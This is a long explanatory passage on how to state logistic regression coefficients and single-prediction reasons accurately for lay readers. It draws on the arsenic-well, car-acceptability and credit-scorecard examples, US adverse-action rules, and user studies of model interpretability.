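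"One more unit raises your risk" is the safest of these sentences. It is true of everyone, like the earlier sentence about a car's better chance with a big boot, but Bob can't tell from it that he would become high-risk, or Alice that she wouldn't.

### One more of what?

All these sentences depend on the unit of measurement. Gelman and Hill's first model of the Bangladeshi wells used only the distance in metres, and its coefficient was −0.0062. They note that this looks low only because it compares a house 90 metres from a safe well with one 91 metres away. With distance in hundreds of metres, the coefficient is −0.62. The model makes exactly the same predictions, but distance sounds much more important in "Every 100 metres cuts the odds of switching nearly in half" than in "Each metre multiplies the odds of switching by 0.994".

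Comparing two features by their coefficients is risky because a coefficient's size depends on the feature's units. After adding arsenic to the model, Gelman and Hill got coefficients of −0.90 for each 100 metres of distance and 0.46 for each unit of arsenic (100 micrograms per litre). The households in the data didn't differ much in distance, which had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 38 metres, while arsenic had a standard deviation of 1.10 units. A difference of one standard deviation changes the log-odds by 0.34 for distance and 0.51 for arsenic, so arsenic has the larger effect on this scale even though its coefficient is closer to zero.

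In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) proposes this scaling as a default because it also makes the coefficients comparable with those of yes-or-no features. Lay readers won't know what two standard deviations are, but a writer can express them in ordinary units, for example by comparing a household 10 metres from a safe well with one 86 metres away.

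### "All else being equal"

A coefficient describes how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others don't. But in real life, some features change together. An applicant who stays in her job for another year will also be a year older. If the model uses both age and years of employment, "Each additional year in your job lowers your risk, all else being equal" compares her with someone of the same age who has been in their job longer. To work out how her own risk will change over that year, one would have to add the two coefficients, and the sum might have the opposite sign from the employment coefficient. The child-welfare model in Colorado had separate features for age and age group, so some birthdays changed both.

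Features that tend to move together also affect each other's coefficients. When Gelman and Hill added arsenic to their model, the coefficient for distance went from −0.62 to −0.90. They explain that wells far from a safe well were also likely to contain more arsenic. Distance discouraged people from switching wells, but higher arsenic encouraged them, and the first model's coefficient for distance combined both effects.

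Each extra 100 metres multiplies the odds of switching by 0.54 in the first model and by 0.41 in the second. Both figures are correct for their own models. The first model compares households at different distances regardless of arsenic level, while the second compares households at different distances with the same arsenic level. A reader who sees only "Distance lowers the odds of switching" can't tell which comparison was made.

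Some models contain *interactions*, which are terms that multiply two features together. When Gelman and Hill added one for distance and arsenic, the coefficient for distance alone became −0.58. That coefficient applies only to households with no arsenic in their wells, and the dataset has none. At the average arsenic level, the coefficient for distance is −0.88. In a model like this, any true statement about the effect of distance on the odds has to mention arsenic.

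### Five in each half, 3.4 in the whole

Adding a feature to a logistic regression can change the coefficients of the other features, even if the new feature is unrelated to them. This does not happen in ordinary linear regression.

Suppose half of a population has a starting risk of 10% and the other half has a starting risk of 50%. A feature has an odds ratio of 5 in each half and is equally common in both. One more unit of the feature raises the risk from 10% to 35.7% in the first half and from 50% to 83.3% in the second. Someone who doesn't know which half anyone belongs to sees only the average risk, which rises from 30% to 59.5%. That raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.47, an odds ratio of 3.4.

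The combined odds ratio of 3.4 is correct, even though the odds ratio is 5 in each half. It is lower because each half has its own S-shaped curve, shifted relative to the other, and averaging the two gives a curve that is less steep than either.

*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows with a similar example that the difference grows as the starting risks move apart. If the two halves start at 10% and 90%, the odds ratio for the whole population is only 2. Statisticians call the odds ratio *non-collapsible* for this reason. *On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* (2015) points out that the difference occurs even in experiments that assign treatment at random.

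Percentage points are easier to combine. The feature adds 25.7 points in the first half and 33.3 in the second, and the 29.5 points for the whole population are the average of the two. The risk ratios are 3.6 and 1.7, and the overall one, 2.0, lies between them. But putting the average starting risk of 30% into the formula for risk ratios gives 2.3, which is too high. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* (2022) warns that the formula exaggerates like this if the outcome is common and starting risks vary a lot. The formula is exact for Alice because it uses her own starting risk.

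Now imagine two lenders with the same customers, where only the first knows which half each customer belongs to. The first can truthfully tell customers that a feature multiplies their odds by 5, and the second that it multiplies them by 3.4. The difference comes entirely from what else is in the model, but a customer who heard both numbers would reasonably think that the first lender is stricter about this feature. In *Logistic Regression: Why We Cannot Do What We Think We Can Do*, Mood (2010) warns against comparing odds ratios between models with different features, between groups, or between samples.

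Norton and Dowd (2018) conclude in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* that "there is no single odds ratio" for a feature. They consider it factually incorrect to write "The estimated odds ratio is 1.5" without saying what else the model includes. They suggest a replacement of about 70 words, in which they list the other features, explain that a different list would give a different result, and warn against two kinds of comparison.

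That may be reasonable in a research article, where readers want to learn about smoking or income in general, but an explanation of one lender's model has a narrower scope. "In our model, one more unit multiplies your odds by five" is exactly true, and the words "in our model" convey most of what the longer version says. They may not stop the customer from comparing two letters, though.

Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, would keep odds ratios for general claims and recommend a version that describes the whole population, like the 3.4 above. They argue that omitted features don't affect this version arbitrarily and that sociologists should report it alongside average marginal effects. This would help researchers who compare studies but not Alice, whose own odds go up by a factor of 5.

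### When the sign looks wrong

Even the claim that a feature "raises" or "lowers" the chance of an outcome can be hard to accept. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regressions to tell five-star Amazon reviews from one-star reviews, using single words as features. They trained a separate model for each of five product categories, with 200,000 reviews for each. In these models, "problems" made a positive prediction more likely and "fit" made a negative one more likely.

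Both signs make sense in the context of the reviews. Happy customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems", but in a model that scores each word separately, the "no" doesn't change the weight of "problems". People expect a car part to fit and rarely praise it for fitting, so the word mostly appears when something doesn't fit.

"The word 'problems' makes the model more likely to class a review as positive" is true and easy to read, but it doesn't make sense to most people without the reason. Qu and colleagues tested this with 300 people, who each judged four words chosen for being puzzling. Participants who got no help guessed the direction of a word's effect correctly half the time, no better than chance.

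Some participants got a pie chart with the shares of positive and negative reviews that contained the word. They guessed the direction more accurately than people who got no help, but they didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Participants did best overall when they also saw example reviews or typical phrases. An explanation of a surprising coefficient may therefore need an extra sentence about the data, such as "People often write that they had no problems."

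A feature can get a coefficient without being related to the outcome at all. Suppose a clinic weighs its patients fully dressed and also records the weight of their clothes. Patients' body weight affects their risk of a disease, but the weight of their clothes doesn't. The model has to subtract the clothes from the reading on the scales to get body weight, so it might have a coefficient of 0.05 for each kilogram on the scales and −0.05 for each kilogram of clothing. Statisticians call a feature like the weight of the clothes a *suppressor*, because it removes something irrelevant from another feature.

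"Heavier clothes lower your risk, all else being equal" is true of this model, because if two patients have the same reading on the scales, the one in heavier clothes has a lighter body and so a lower predicted risk. But a patient who puts on a two-kilogram coat adds two kilograms to both the scale reading and the clothing weight, so her log-odds change by 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. A lay reader would almost certainly take the sentence to be about putting on a coat rather than comparing two patients.

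The sign can even be the opposite of what a direct comparison of patients would show. If larger people tend to wear heavier clothes, patients with heavier clothes will have a higher risk on average, even though the coefficient for clothes is negative. *Regression and Causality* (2020) notes that a coefficient can differ in sign from the overall odds ratio. A company that checks its explanations only against common sense or simple averages might "correct" the sentence about clothes and make it false.

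### From the model to the world

A coefficient may also be a bad guide to what would happen if someone changed the feature. Qu and colleagues mention a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The usual explanation is that doctors treated these patients more intensively because they were in greater danger. If a model has learned this pattern, it is true that the model gives patients with asthma a lower risk, but false that asthma protects them from dying of pneumonia. A hospital that believed asthma was protective might send home the patients who most need care.

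A logistic regression finds features that help predict an outcome, whether they cause it, result from the same cause or affect how people respond to it. When Gelman and Hill discuss the wells, they write about "differences" instead of "changes" or "effects", because researchers observed the households and didn't decide how far each one lived from a well. But in the malaria trial, the researchers assigned the subsidies at random, so one can say that the subsidy raised the rate of testing.

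This distinction is missing from most of the short sentences above. "One more unit raises your risk" is true if "your risk" means the model's output, but most people would take it to mean their actual chance of defaulting. Suppose the feature is the number of loans Alice has applied for this year. People who are short of money probably apply for more loans, so the number of applications can predict defaults without causing them. If Alice doesn't apply for another loan, her predicted risk stays at 10% instead of rising to 36%, but she has no more money than before.

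Whether this matters depends on what Alice wants. If she wants a loan, the lender will look at her predicted risk, so the sentence is good advice. If she is worried about repaying it, the same sentence could mislead her. Writing "your predicted risk" instead of "your risk" makes the sentence accurate, though she has to notice the added word.

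## Giving short reasons for a single prediction

A coefficient describes how a model's predictions differ between one case and another, but people who receive a prediction often ask which facts about them counted most. To answer, a writer has to pick a few of the model's features, and that requires a measure of how much each feature counted in that person's case.

### Compared with what?

The usual measure is a feature's *contribution*, the amount that it adds to the log-odds of one case. A contribution always starts from some baseline. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, give the formula for a model without interactions:

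contribution = coefficient × (value in this case − value in the baseline)

Nair and colleagues work at the American bank Wells Fargo, and their baseline is an applicant the bank would accept. The formula works with any baseline. For features that are categories, as in the car model, one subtracts the coefficient of the baseline's value from the coefficient of the car's value.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of heart disease for every year of a patient's age, and the patient is 40. Her age contributes 0.05 × 40 = +2.0 if the baseline is age zero, but 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5 if the baseline is the average patient's age of 50. Depending on the baseline, a doctor could truthfully tell her that her age raised her predicted risk or that it lowered it. "Compared with our average patient, your age lowered your predicted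 risk" is probably the more useful sentence, since she is more likely to compare herself with other patients than with a newborn.

The same thing happens with the sample car from the earlier sections. These are its contributions from three baselines:

| Value of the sample car | From the average car | From the best car | From the worst car |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price | −0.45 | −1.39 | +0.66 |
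| High maintenance cost | −0.29 | −0.97 | +0.68 |
| Four doors | +0.19 | −0.06 | +0.73 |
| Four seats | +1.48 | 0 | +4.24 |
| Big boot | +0.43 | 0 | +1.06 |
| Medium safety | +0.94 | −0.70 | +3.52 |
| Log-odds of the baseline | −1.67 | 3.75 | −10.26 |

Each column adds up to the same log-odds of 0.63. Having four seats is the largest contribution when the car is compared with the average or the worst car, but it contributes nothing in a comparison with the best car, which also has four seats. Medium safety counts in the car's favor when it is compared with the average car but against it when it is compared with the best.

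Sometimes the baseline is just the software's default. Software for logistic regression often sets the coefficient of one value of each feature to zero and measures the others relative to it. Statisticians call that value the *reference category*. If the software happened to pick the best value of each feature, its printout would show contributions measured against the best car. The predictions would be the same, but anyone who copied reasons from the printout would find only faults.

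### 23 points and 18 points make 30

Contributions add up exactly on the log-odds scale. Most readers would rather have percentage points, but contributions expressed that way don't add up exactly. If the sample car had a low price instead of a high one, its probability of being acceptable would rise by 23 points, from 65% to 88%. A low maintenance cost instead of a high one would add 18 points. Both changes together would add only 30 points, not 41, because the S-shaped curve flattens near the top.

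The price's share of the 30 points therefore depends on which change comes first. If the price changes first, it accounts for 23 points and maintenance for the other 7. If maintenance changes first, it accounts for 18 and the price for 12. A popular method named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley averages over every possible order. Here it assigns 17.5 points to the price and 12.4 to maintenance, which add up to 30 apart from rounding. But changing the price wouldn't move the probability by 17.5 points in either order, so it would be wrong to read that figure as a forecast.

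Nair and colleagues prefer to divide up the log-odds, which requires no averaging for a plain logistic regression but does for models with interactions. The resulting amounts are in a unit the reader doesn't know. A writer can drop the unit by comparing two features, as in "The high price counted about one and a half times as much against this car as the high maintenance cost." This is true if the contributions are measured relative to the average car, but relative to the worst car, they are nearly equal and both count in the car's favour.

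### Large coefficients, large contributions and decisions

A short reason for a prediction should name the features with the largest contributions, which aren't always those with the largest coefficients. In Gelman and Hill's model of the Bangladeshi wells, the coefficient is −0.90 for each 100 metres to a safe well and 0.46 for each unit of arsenic. When a household 40 metres from a safe well with 3 units of arsenic is compared with one 50 metres away with 1 unit, distance contributes −0.90 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.09 and arsenic contributes 0.46 × (3 − 1) = 0.92. Arsenic is therefore by far the better reason for the first household's prediction, even though its coefficient is about half as large.

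In the car model, the most extreme coefficients belong to two seats (−2.76) and low safety (−2.58). The sample car has neither.

Even a large contribution may not change the decision. The low price of the best car in the table contributes 0.94 compared with the average car, more than its doors, boot or maintenance cost, but the model would accept this car at any price. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes this point about importance weights in general. In its example, an applicant learns that her income and the size of the loan were the two most important features in a refusal. She still can't tell whether she would have to change one or both to get the loan, or whether even changing both would fail.

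### Weight of evidence

Another additive measure, the *weight of evidence*, starts from the data instead of the coefficients. It compares how common a fact is among cases with the outcome and among cases without it:

weight of evidence = ln(probability of the fact if the outcome is yes / probability of the fact if it is no)

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use the example of a fever that is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it. Its weight of evidence for flu is ln 2, or 0.69. Bayes' rule then gives

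log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + weight of evidence

so the explanation keeps apart how common flu is and what the fever adds. This separation is useful for the car model. In the evenly split data, the log-odds before any evidence are 0, and the sample car's features add 0.63. Correcting for the discarded cars lowers the starting point to −0.85, but the features still add 0.63. "This car's features speak in its favour" is therefore true with or without the discarded cars, although the decision changes.

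Dividing the total among the features is harder, because features often contain some of the same information. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records in which people who used little of their credit limit rarely defaulted. Taken alone, low use had a weight of evidence of −1.71 for default. Given the rest of the record, it averaged only −0.49 for people with established credit files, because their payment history already contained much of the same information.

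A feature's contribution can differ from its weight of evidence for similar reasons. In the previous section's example, the weight of a patient's clothes is no evidence of disease on its own, but it has a coefficient and therefore a contribution.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people's confidence follows log-odds, though this doesn't mean people can read a number on that scale. The researchers interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who used a tool based on weights of evidence. Most could use it to answer questions, but some struggled with the idea of a probability before considering the evidence. Lay readers would presumably find this at least as hard.

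### Three recipes for a sentence

Maruf and colleagues wrote programs that turn the car model's coefficients into short explanations. The programs use the coefficients as printed, which makes the average car the baseline.

A *simple* explanation names the fewest favourable values that can outweigh everything unfavourable. For the sample car, the program works like this:

1. It separates the values that favour the predicted outcome from those that count against it.
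2. It adds the unfavourable values to the intercept: −1.67 − 0.45 − 0.29 = −2.41.
3. It adds the most favourable value. Four seats bring the sum to −0.93, so the car would still be unacceptable.
4. It adds the next most favourable value, and continues until the sum gives the right prediction. Medium safety brings the sum to 0.01, and the program stops.

It then fills in a template, and the reader learns that the AI system accepts the car "mainly because" it has four seats and a medium safety rating.

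A *conservative* explanation is for readers who may find the prediction surprising. It begins by acknowledging the value that counts most heavily against the prediction, along with any others that count at least 75% as much. The high buying price contributes −0.45, and 75% of that is −0.34. The high maintenance cost contributes only −0.29, so the explanation begins "Even though this car has a high buying price" and doesn't mention maintenance.

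The conservative explanation ends with a counterfactual statement, which describes what would have changed the decision. To find it, the program sorts the features by the largest drop in the sum that a new value could cause. It then tries the top feature's values, from the smallest drop to the largest. For the sample car, it starts with the seats. More than four seats would lower the sum by only 0.20, so the program then tries two seats, which would lower the sum by 4.24 and make the car unacceptable. If that hadn't been enough, the program would have kept the change and gone on to safety.

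A *unifying* explanation adds a frequency to the simple one. The program finds all the training cars that share the named values and counts how many get the same prediction. For cars with four seats and medium safety, the count is 85 out of 100.

### Is "mainly because" true?

The phrase has no fixed meaning, so we have to define it before we can check it. In Maruf and colleagues' program, it means that the named values together outweigh the intercept and everything unfavourable. By this definition the sentence is true of the sample car, but only just, by 2.42 to 2.41. Any set of reasons that passes this test has to include both medium safety and four seats, because the favourable values add up to only 2.10 without medium safety and to even less without four seats.

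However, the margin of 0.01 is smaller than the possible rounding error. The comparison uses five printed numbers, each of which can be off by 0.005, so the total error can be up to 0.025. The margin was presumably positive before rounding, since the program stopped after two reasons. With a slightly different coefficient, the program would have added the big boot as a third reason, though the model would be practically the same.

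The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose we rewrite the model so that the worst value of every feature has a coefficient of zero. Every prediction stays the same, but the intercept is now −10.26, and the program has to name all six values to outweigh it. If the best values have coefficients of zero instead, the intercept of 3.75 is enough to accept the car even with all its faults. The program always names at least one value, so it would choose four seats or the big boot, even though both have coefficients of zero.

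Many readers will take "because" to mean more than this. They may wrongly think four seats and medium safety are enough to make a car acceptable. A car with these two values and the worst of everything else has a sum of −2.50, or an 8% probability of being acceptable.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, use this stricter sense of a reason and look for a smallest set of values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. For a linear classifier, one can find such a set by starting from the worst case and adding the values that improve on it most. The worst car has a sum of −10.26, so the sample car's values have to add more than 10.26 to guarantee acceptance. All six together add 10.89, but without the price, which adds the least, they add only 10.23. So the only reason that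 guarantees acceptance is the complete description of the car.

A reason like that is sound but explains very little. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) identifies the size of explanations as one of the most visible limitations of this approach, and studies reasons that make the decision probable instead of certain. The unifying explanation uses its frequency in a similar way.

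A modest sentence about the sample car avoids the problem: "Compared with an average car, its four seats and medium safety rating counted most in its favour." It is exactly true, states its baseline and doesn't suggest that the two values would be enough for another car. But it doesn't explain why the car passed, since a car can have two strong points and still fail.

### Six ways to lose the same decision

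The counterfactual statement is easier to check. With two seats, the sample car would be unacceptable, so the sentence is sound. But according to the printed coefficients, a single change to any of the six features would have the same result:

| Change to the sample car | Log-odds | Probability of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Very high price | −0.03 | 49.3% |
| Very high maintenance cost | −0.05 | 48.8% |
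| Two doors | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| Small boot | −0.43 | 39.4% |
| Low safety | −2.89 | 5.3% |
| Two seats | −3.61 | 2.6% |

(The result for the price is uncertain. It depends on seven rounded numbers, which can be off by 0.035 in total, so the unrounded model might still accept the car.)

The program chose the most drastic of the six. Maruf and colleagues say they wanted the fewest changes, not the smallest, because people differ in how much they care about seats or maintenance. But a reader who hears only about the seats could easily think that the car is safely acceptable as long as it has more than two seats. She wouldn't know how close the decision was, or that having two doors instead of four would also be enough to reject the car, even though the number of doors can never change a car's log-odds by more than 0.79, the smallest range of any feature in the model.

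Fernández-Loría and colleagues count a set of changes as a counterfactual explanation only if every change in it is needed to alter the decision. By this definition, the sample car has exactly six counterfactual explanations. The milder changes for the worse are three doors, more than four seats and a medium boot, and the model would still accept the car with all three, at a sum of 0.10. All six explanations therefore fit into one sentence: "The model would reject this car if any one of its six features had its worst possible value." This sentence is short, covers every way to lose the decision, and is true as far as the printed coefficients show.

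Most cases aren't that simple. For the best car in the table, having two seats or low safety would each be enough to change the prediction. A very high price and a very high maintenance cost together would fall 0.05 short, but they would be enough if the car also had three doors instead of five. A complete list would have to include many such combinations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise finds in a formal analysis that sufficient reasons for a decision always exist but can be numerous, while necessary reasons are concise but may not exist.

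Somebody usually has to choose which counterfactual statements to give. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal counterfactual as changing as little as possible, but recommends a varied set in many situations. The statements can also give ranges instead of single values. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues found that ranges helped their 252 lay participants understand mock loan decisions.

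Changing "as little as possible" also requires a way to compare different kinds of change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two lenders that scale features by how much they vary in the lender's own data. One might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and the other with $10,000. The two could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither scale reflects how hard it would be for her to earn more or stay in her job longer.

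Barocas and colleagues also warn that the statement is true only if the applicant's other features stay the same, which it doesn't mention. An applicant who hears that a higher income would have got her the loan may move to a better-paid job. If the model also uses length of employment, the move could lower her score by more than the extra income raises it.

### What forty people thought of the explanations

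Maruf and colleagues showed their three types of explanation to 40 people online. Of these, 23 rated their knowledge of machine learning as low and 17 as medium, so not all were strictly lay readers. The participants imagined that they owned a car dealership and were trying out an AI system. Each saw four cars, two that the model accepted and two that it rejected. They first guessed the model's decision, then saw the actual decision with all three explanations side by side, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

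| Average rating | Simple | Conservative | Unifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is complete | 3.71 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| It is misleading, contradictory or irrelevant | 2.12 | 2.30 | 2.14 |
| It helps me understand the AI's reasoning | 4.43 | 5.64 | 5.58 |
| It encourages me to act on the prediction | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| I like it | 3.40 | 5.21 | 5.18 |

People clearly preferred the longer explanations, and they liked the conservative and unifying ones about equally. They found none of the three especially misleading.

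Participants also expected features that the explanations left out. For both rejected cars, the explanations omitted the buying price, which at least 30 of the 40 participants said they had expected. Conservative explanations that omitted an expected feature scored 4.84 for completeness, compared with 5.76 for those that omitted none, and 5.05 compared with 5.86 for liking. The scores for understanding differed less (5.58 and 5.90), and that difference could be due to chance. People who think something is missing will naturally rate an explanation as less complete. Still, the results suggest an easy improvement, which is to mention expected features that hardly counted and say that they hardly counted.

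These ratings measure opinions, not comprehension. The participants guessed the model's decision only before they saw the explanation for that car, and 84% of their guesses were right. Nobody asked them afterwards what the model would decide for a two-door version of the car, or for another car with four seats and medium safety. A participant who wrongly took the two values for a guarantee could still have given the explanation full marks for helping her understand. The low scores for "misleading" are also weak evidence, because the participants never saw the coefficients and couldn't have noticed a false statement about them.

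These opinions may depend on the setting. In an earlier study, *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) found that people especially valued explanations that addressed their expectations when the model's decision wasn't the one they expected. The car study didn't confirm this. Participants who had guessed wrong still liked the longer explanations better, but their other ratings didn't differ reliably. However, only 16% of the guesses were wrong, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

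### How American lenders pick their reasons

In the United States, lenders have selected reasons from scoring models for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by BankersOnline.

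Many of these scores come from a logistic regression in the form of a *scorecard*. As Sudjianto and Burakov describe it, the lender sorts each feature into categories, such as ranges of income, and calculates the weight of evidence for each category. It then fits a logistic regression to these values. The lender multiplies a category's weight of evidence by the feature's coefficient to get the category's contribution to the score, which can be expressed in points. To pick the main reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with a baseline.

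The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives two examples of a baseline. A lender may use the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. Nair and colleagues report that banks commonly compare applicants with the highest or nearly the highest values instead, which they consider less reasonable than using something like the median.

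An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100 shows how much this choice can matter. The applicant has 90 points.

| Feature | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 15 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 12 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 102 | 130 | 210 |

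Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant loses most on length of residence (12 points). Compared with all applicants, she loses most on payment history (20 points), and compared with the maximum, on existing debt (40 points). Any of the three could therefore be given as the main reason for the same refusal by the same model. Existing debt even counts in her favour when she is compared with people who barely passed.

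None of the three baselines shows her what to do next. She is 10 points short and could gain them from any of the four features. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither of the official examples compares an applicant with the point at which the decision changes. Both tend to pick out her greatest weaknesses, which may be hard or impossible to change, rather than the easiest way to pass. Barocas and colleagues see a good argument for this, because she may deserve to know what counted against her even if she can't change it. They also note that it isn't clear whether lenders use the two methods.

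Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of the baseline in their simulated credit records. Their model was an ensemble of decision trees, so the exact figures don't carry over to logistic regression. They first compared each refused applicant with a random sample of people who had barely passed, and then with those among them who most resembled the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. In the most striking case they describe, the applicant had recently fallen far behind on a debt and was using 53% of her credit limit. Her late payments were the leading reason in the first comparison. Her use of credit was the leading reason in the second, where everyone she was compared with had also paid late.

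The rules require sound reasons. According to the CFPB, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness, and may not substitute one that sounds more plausible.

US lending rules require much less completeness. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The rules don't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score to list up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of credit enquiries is one of them. This list doesn't replace the reasons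 for the refusal.

The 2026 changes to Regulation B left these requirements in place. The new rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the rule's three major changes, which concern indirect discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The applicant with 90 points can therefore still receive a letter that gives "length of residence" as the main reason without mentioning the people the lender compared her with.

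## Can lay people work with the coefficients?

The 40 people who rated explanations of the car model never had to use them. Other researchers have set tasks with right and wrong answers, mostly of three kinds. In the first, people *simulate* the model, which means working out its output for a given case. In the second, they work out how the output would change if a feature changed. The third tests whether they notice when the model is wrong.

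In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) sorted the tests in 32 studies along similar lines, leaving out subjective ratings. They treat simulation and what-if questions as two ways to measure knowledge of the model. Noticing mistakes also requires knowledge of the subject, because readers need some idea of what the right answer would look like. Chen and colleagues show formally that an explanation derived from a model can't, by itself, help anyone see where the model goes wrong. Someone refused a loan may want to check the score, find out what would change it, and spot an error.

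### A worksheet for logistic regression

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested logistic regression directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education and analysed the responses of the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked with a logistic regression, a decision tree and a small neural network (a model that passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums).

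The features had letters instead of names, and the data were artificial, so nobody could answer from experience. For the logistic regression, people filled in a worksheet. The version with five features went like this:

1. Multiply each feature by its coefficient (*a* by 0.2, *b* by −0.09, and so on).
2. Add up the five products.
3. Add 0.02, the intercept.
4. Calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), for instance by typing it into Google.
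5. Answer "yes" if the result is 0.5 or more, and otherwise "no".

Step 4 is the logistic function, with e rounded to 2.7. As with the car model, checking whether the total was negative would have been enough, but this shortcut wasn't on the worksheet.

Slack and colleagues then changed one feature and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their finished calculation but had no blanks for redoing it. Anyone who understood the worksheet could adjust the old total instead of starting again. For example, if *a* rises by 18, the total rises by 18 × 0.2 = 3.6, so a total of −3 would become 0.6 and the answer would change from "no" to "yes".

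| Model | Simulated it correctly | Answered the what-if question correctly | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The researchers balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both. They concluded that logistic regression is "locally interpretable", meaning people can follow it for one case and for small changes to that case.

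This conclusion is too favorable. Statistical tests rule out that everyone was guessing, but they don't show that most people could do the tasks. Participants got both questions right 46% of the time, less than the 50% expected from someone who simulated the model perfectly and then tossed a coin for the what-if question.

We can roughly estimate how many people could work with the model by supposing that some always knew the answer and the rest guessed. If 27% knew how to simulate it and half of the other 73% guessed correctly, about 64% would be right, as in the table. The same calculation gives 25% for the what-if question and 28% for both together. All three results are consistent with only about a quarter of the participants being able to use the logistic regression. For the decision tree, the estimate is a little over half.

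People don't divide so neatly into those who know and those who guess, since some probably understood the worksheet and made a slip. In Slack and colleagues' printed example, the first product is −218 × 0.2 = −43.6, and losing the minus sign changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Still, people who simulated the model correctly were more likely to get the what-if question right (72%) than those who didn't (46%, which is no better than guessing).

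Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a minimum that people must be able to do before anyone calls a model interpretable. Passing therefore wouldn't prove much, especially as a person can fill in a worksheet without knowing what the model is for. The models were also small, and the researchers dropped a planned ten-feature version because pilot participants took so long.

The car model might be easier than its six features suggest, because it needs no multiplication. But people did much better with the decision tree, perhaps because reading it takes no arithmetic at all.

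### Two coefficients or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues put coefficients into plain English instead. Their linear regression predicted apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

The instructions for the simplest version explained that "each bathroom is worth $350,000". Each square foot added another $1,000, and the model then subtracted an "adjustment factor" of $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives

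$350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group saw a model with these two features and their coefficients, and another saw a model with eight features and their coefficients. Two more groups used the same models with the coefficients hidden, and the last had no model. Apart from one apartment near the end, the two models gave the same predictions after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so the groups with a model differed only in what they could see of it.

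Participants practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's prediction and the actual price. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. The people who could see two coefficients did best. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other three groups with a model.

The people who could see eight coefficients were worst at predicting the model, even worse than people who saw no coefficients, only examples. By the same kind of calculation, they were about 0.6 standard deviations behind the average of the other groups. Yet their explanation was as sound as the short one and covered a larger model completely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned to test this and noticed it afterward, but it happened again in their second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by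 ten.

Besides the number of coefficients, the sign of one may have been a problem. The eight-feature model subtracted money for each additional room, to compensate for what it had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that people found this confusing or took it for a mistake. People might react the same way to the coefficient for the word "problems" in the Amazon reviews.

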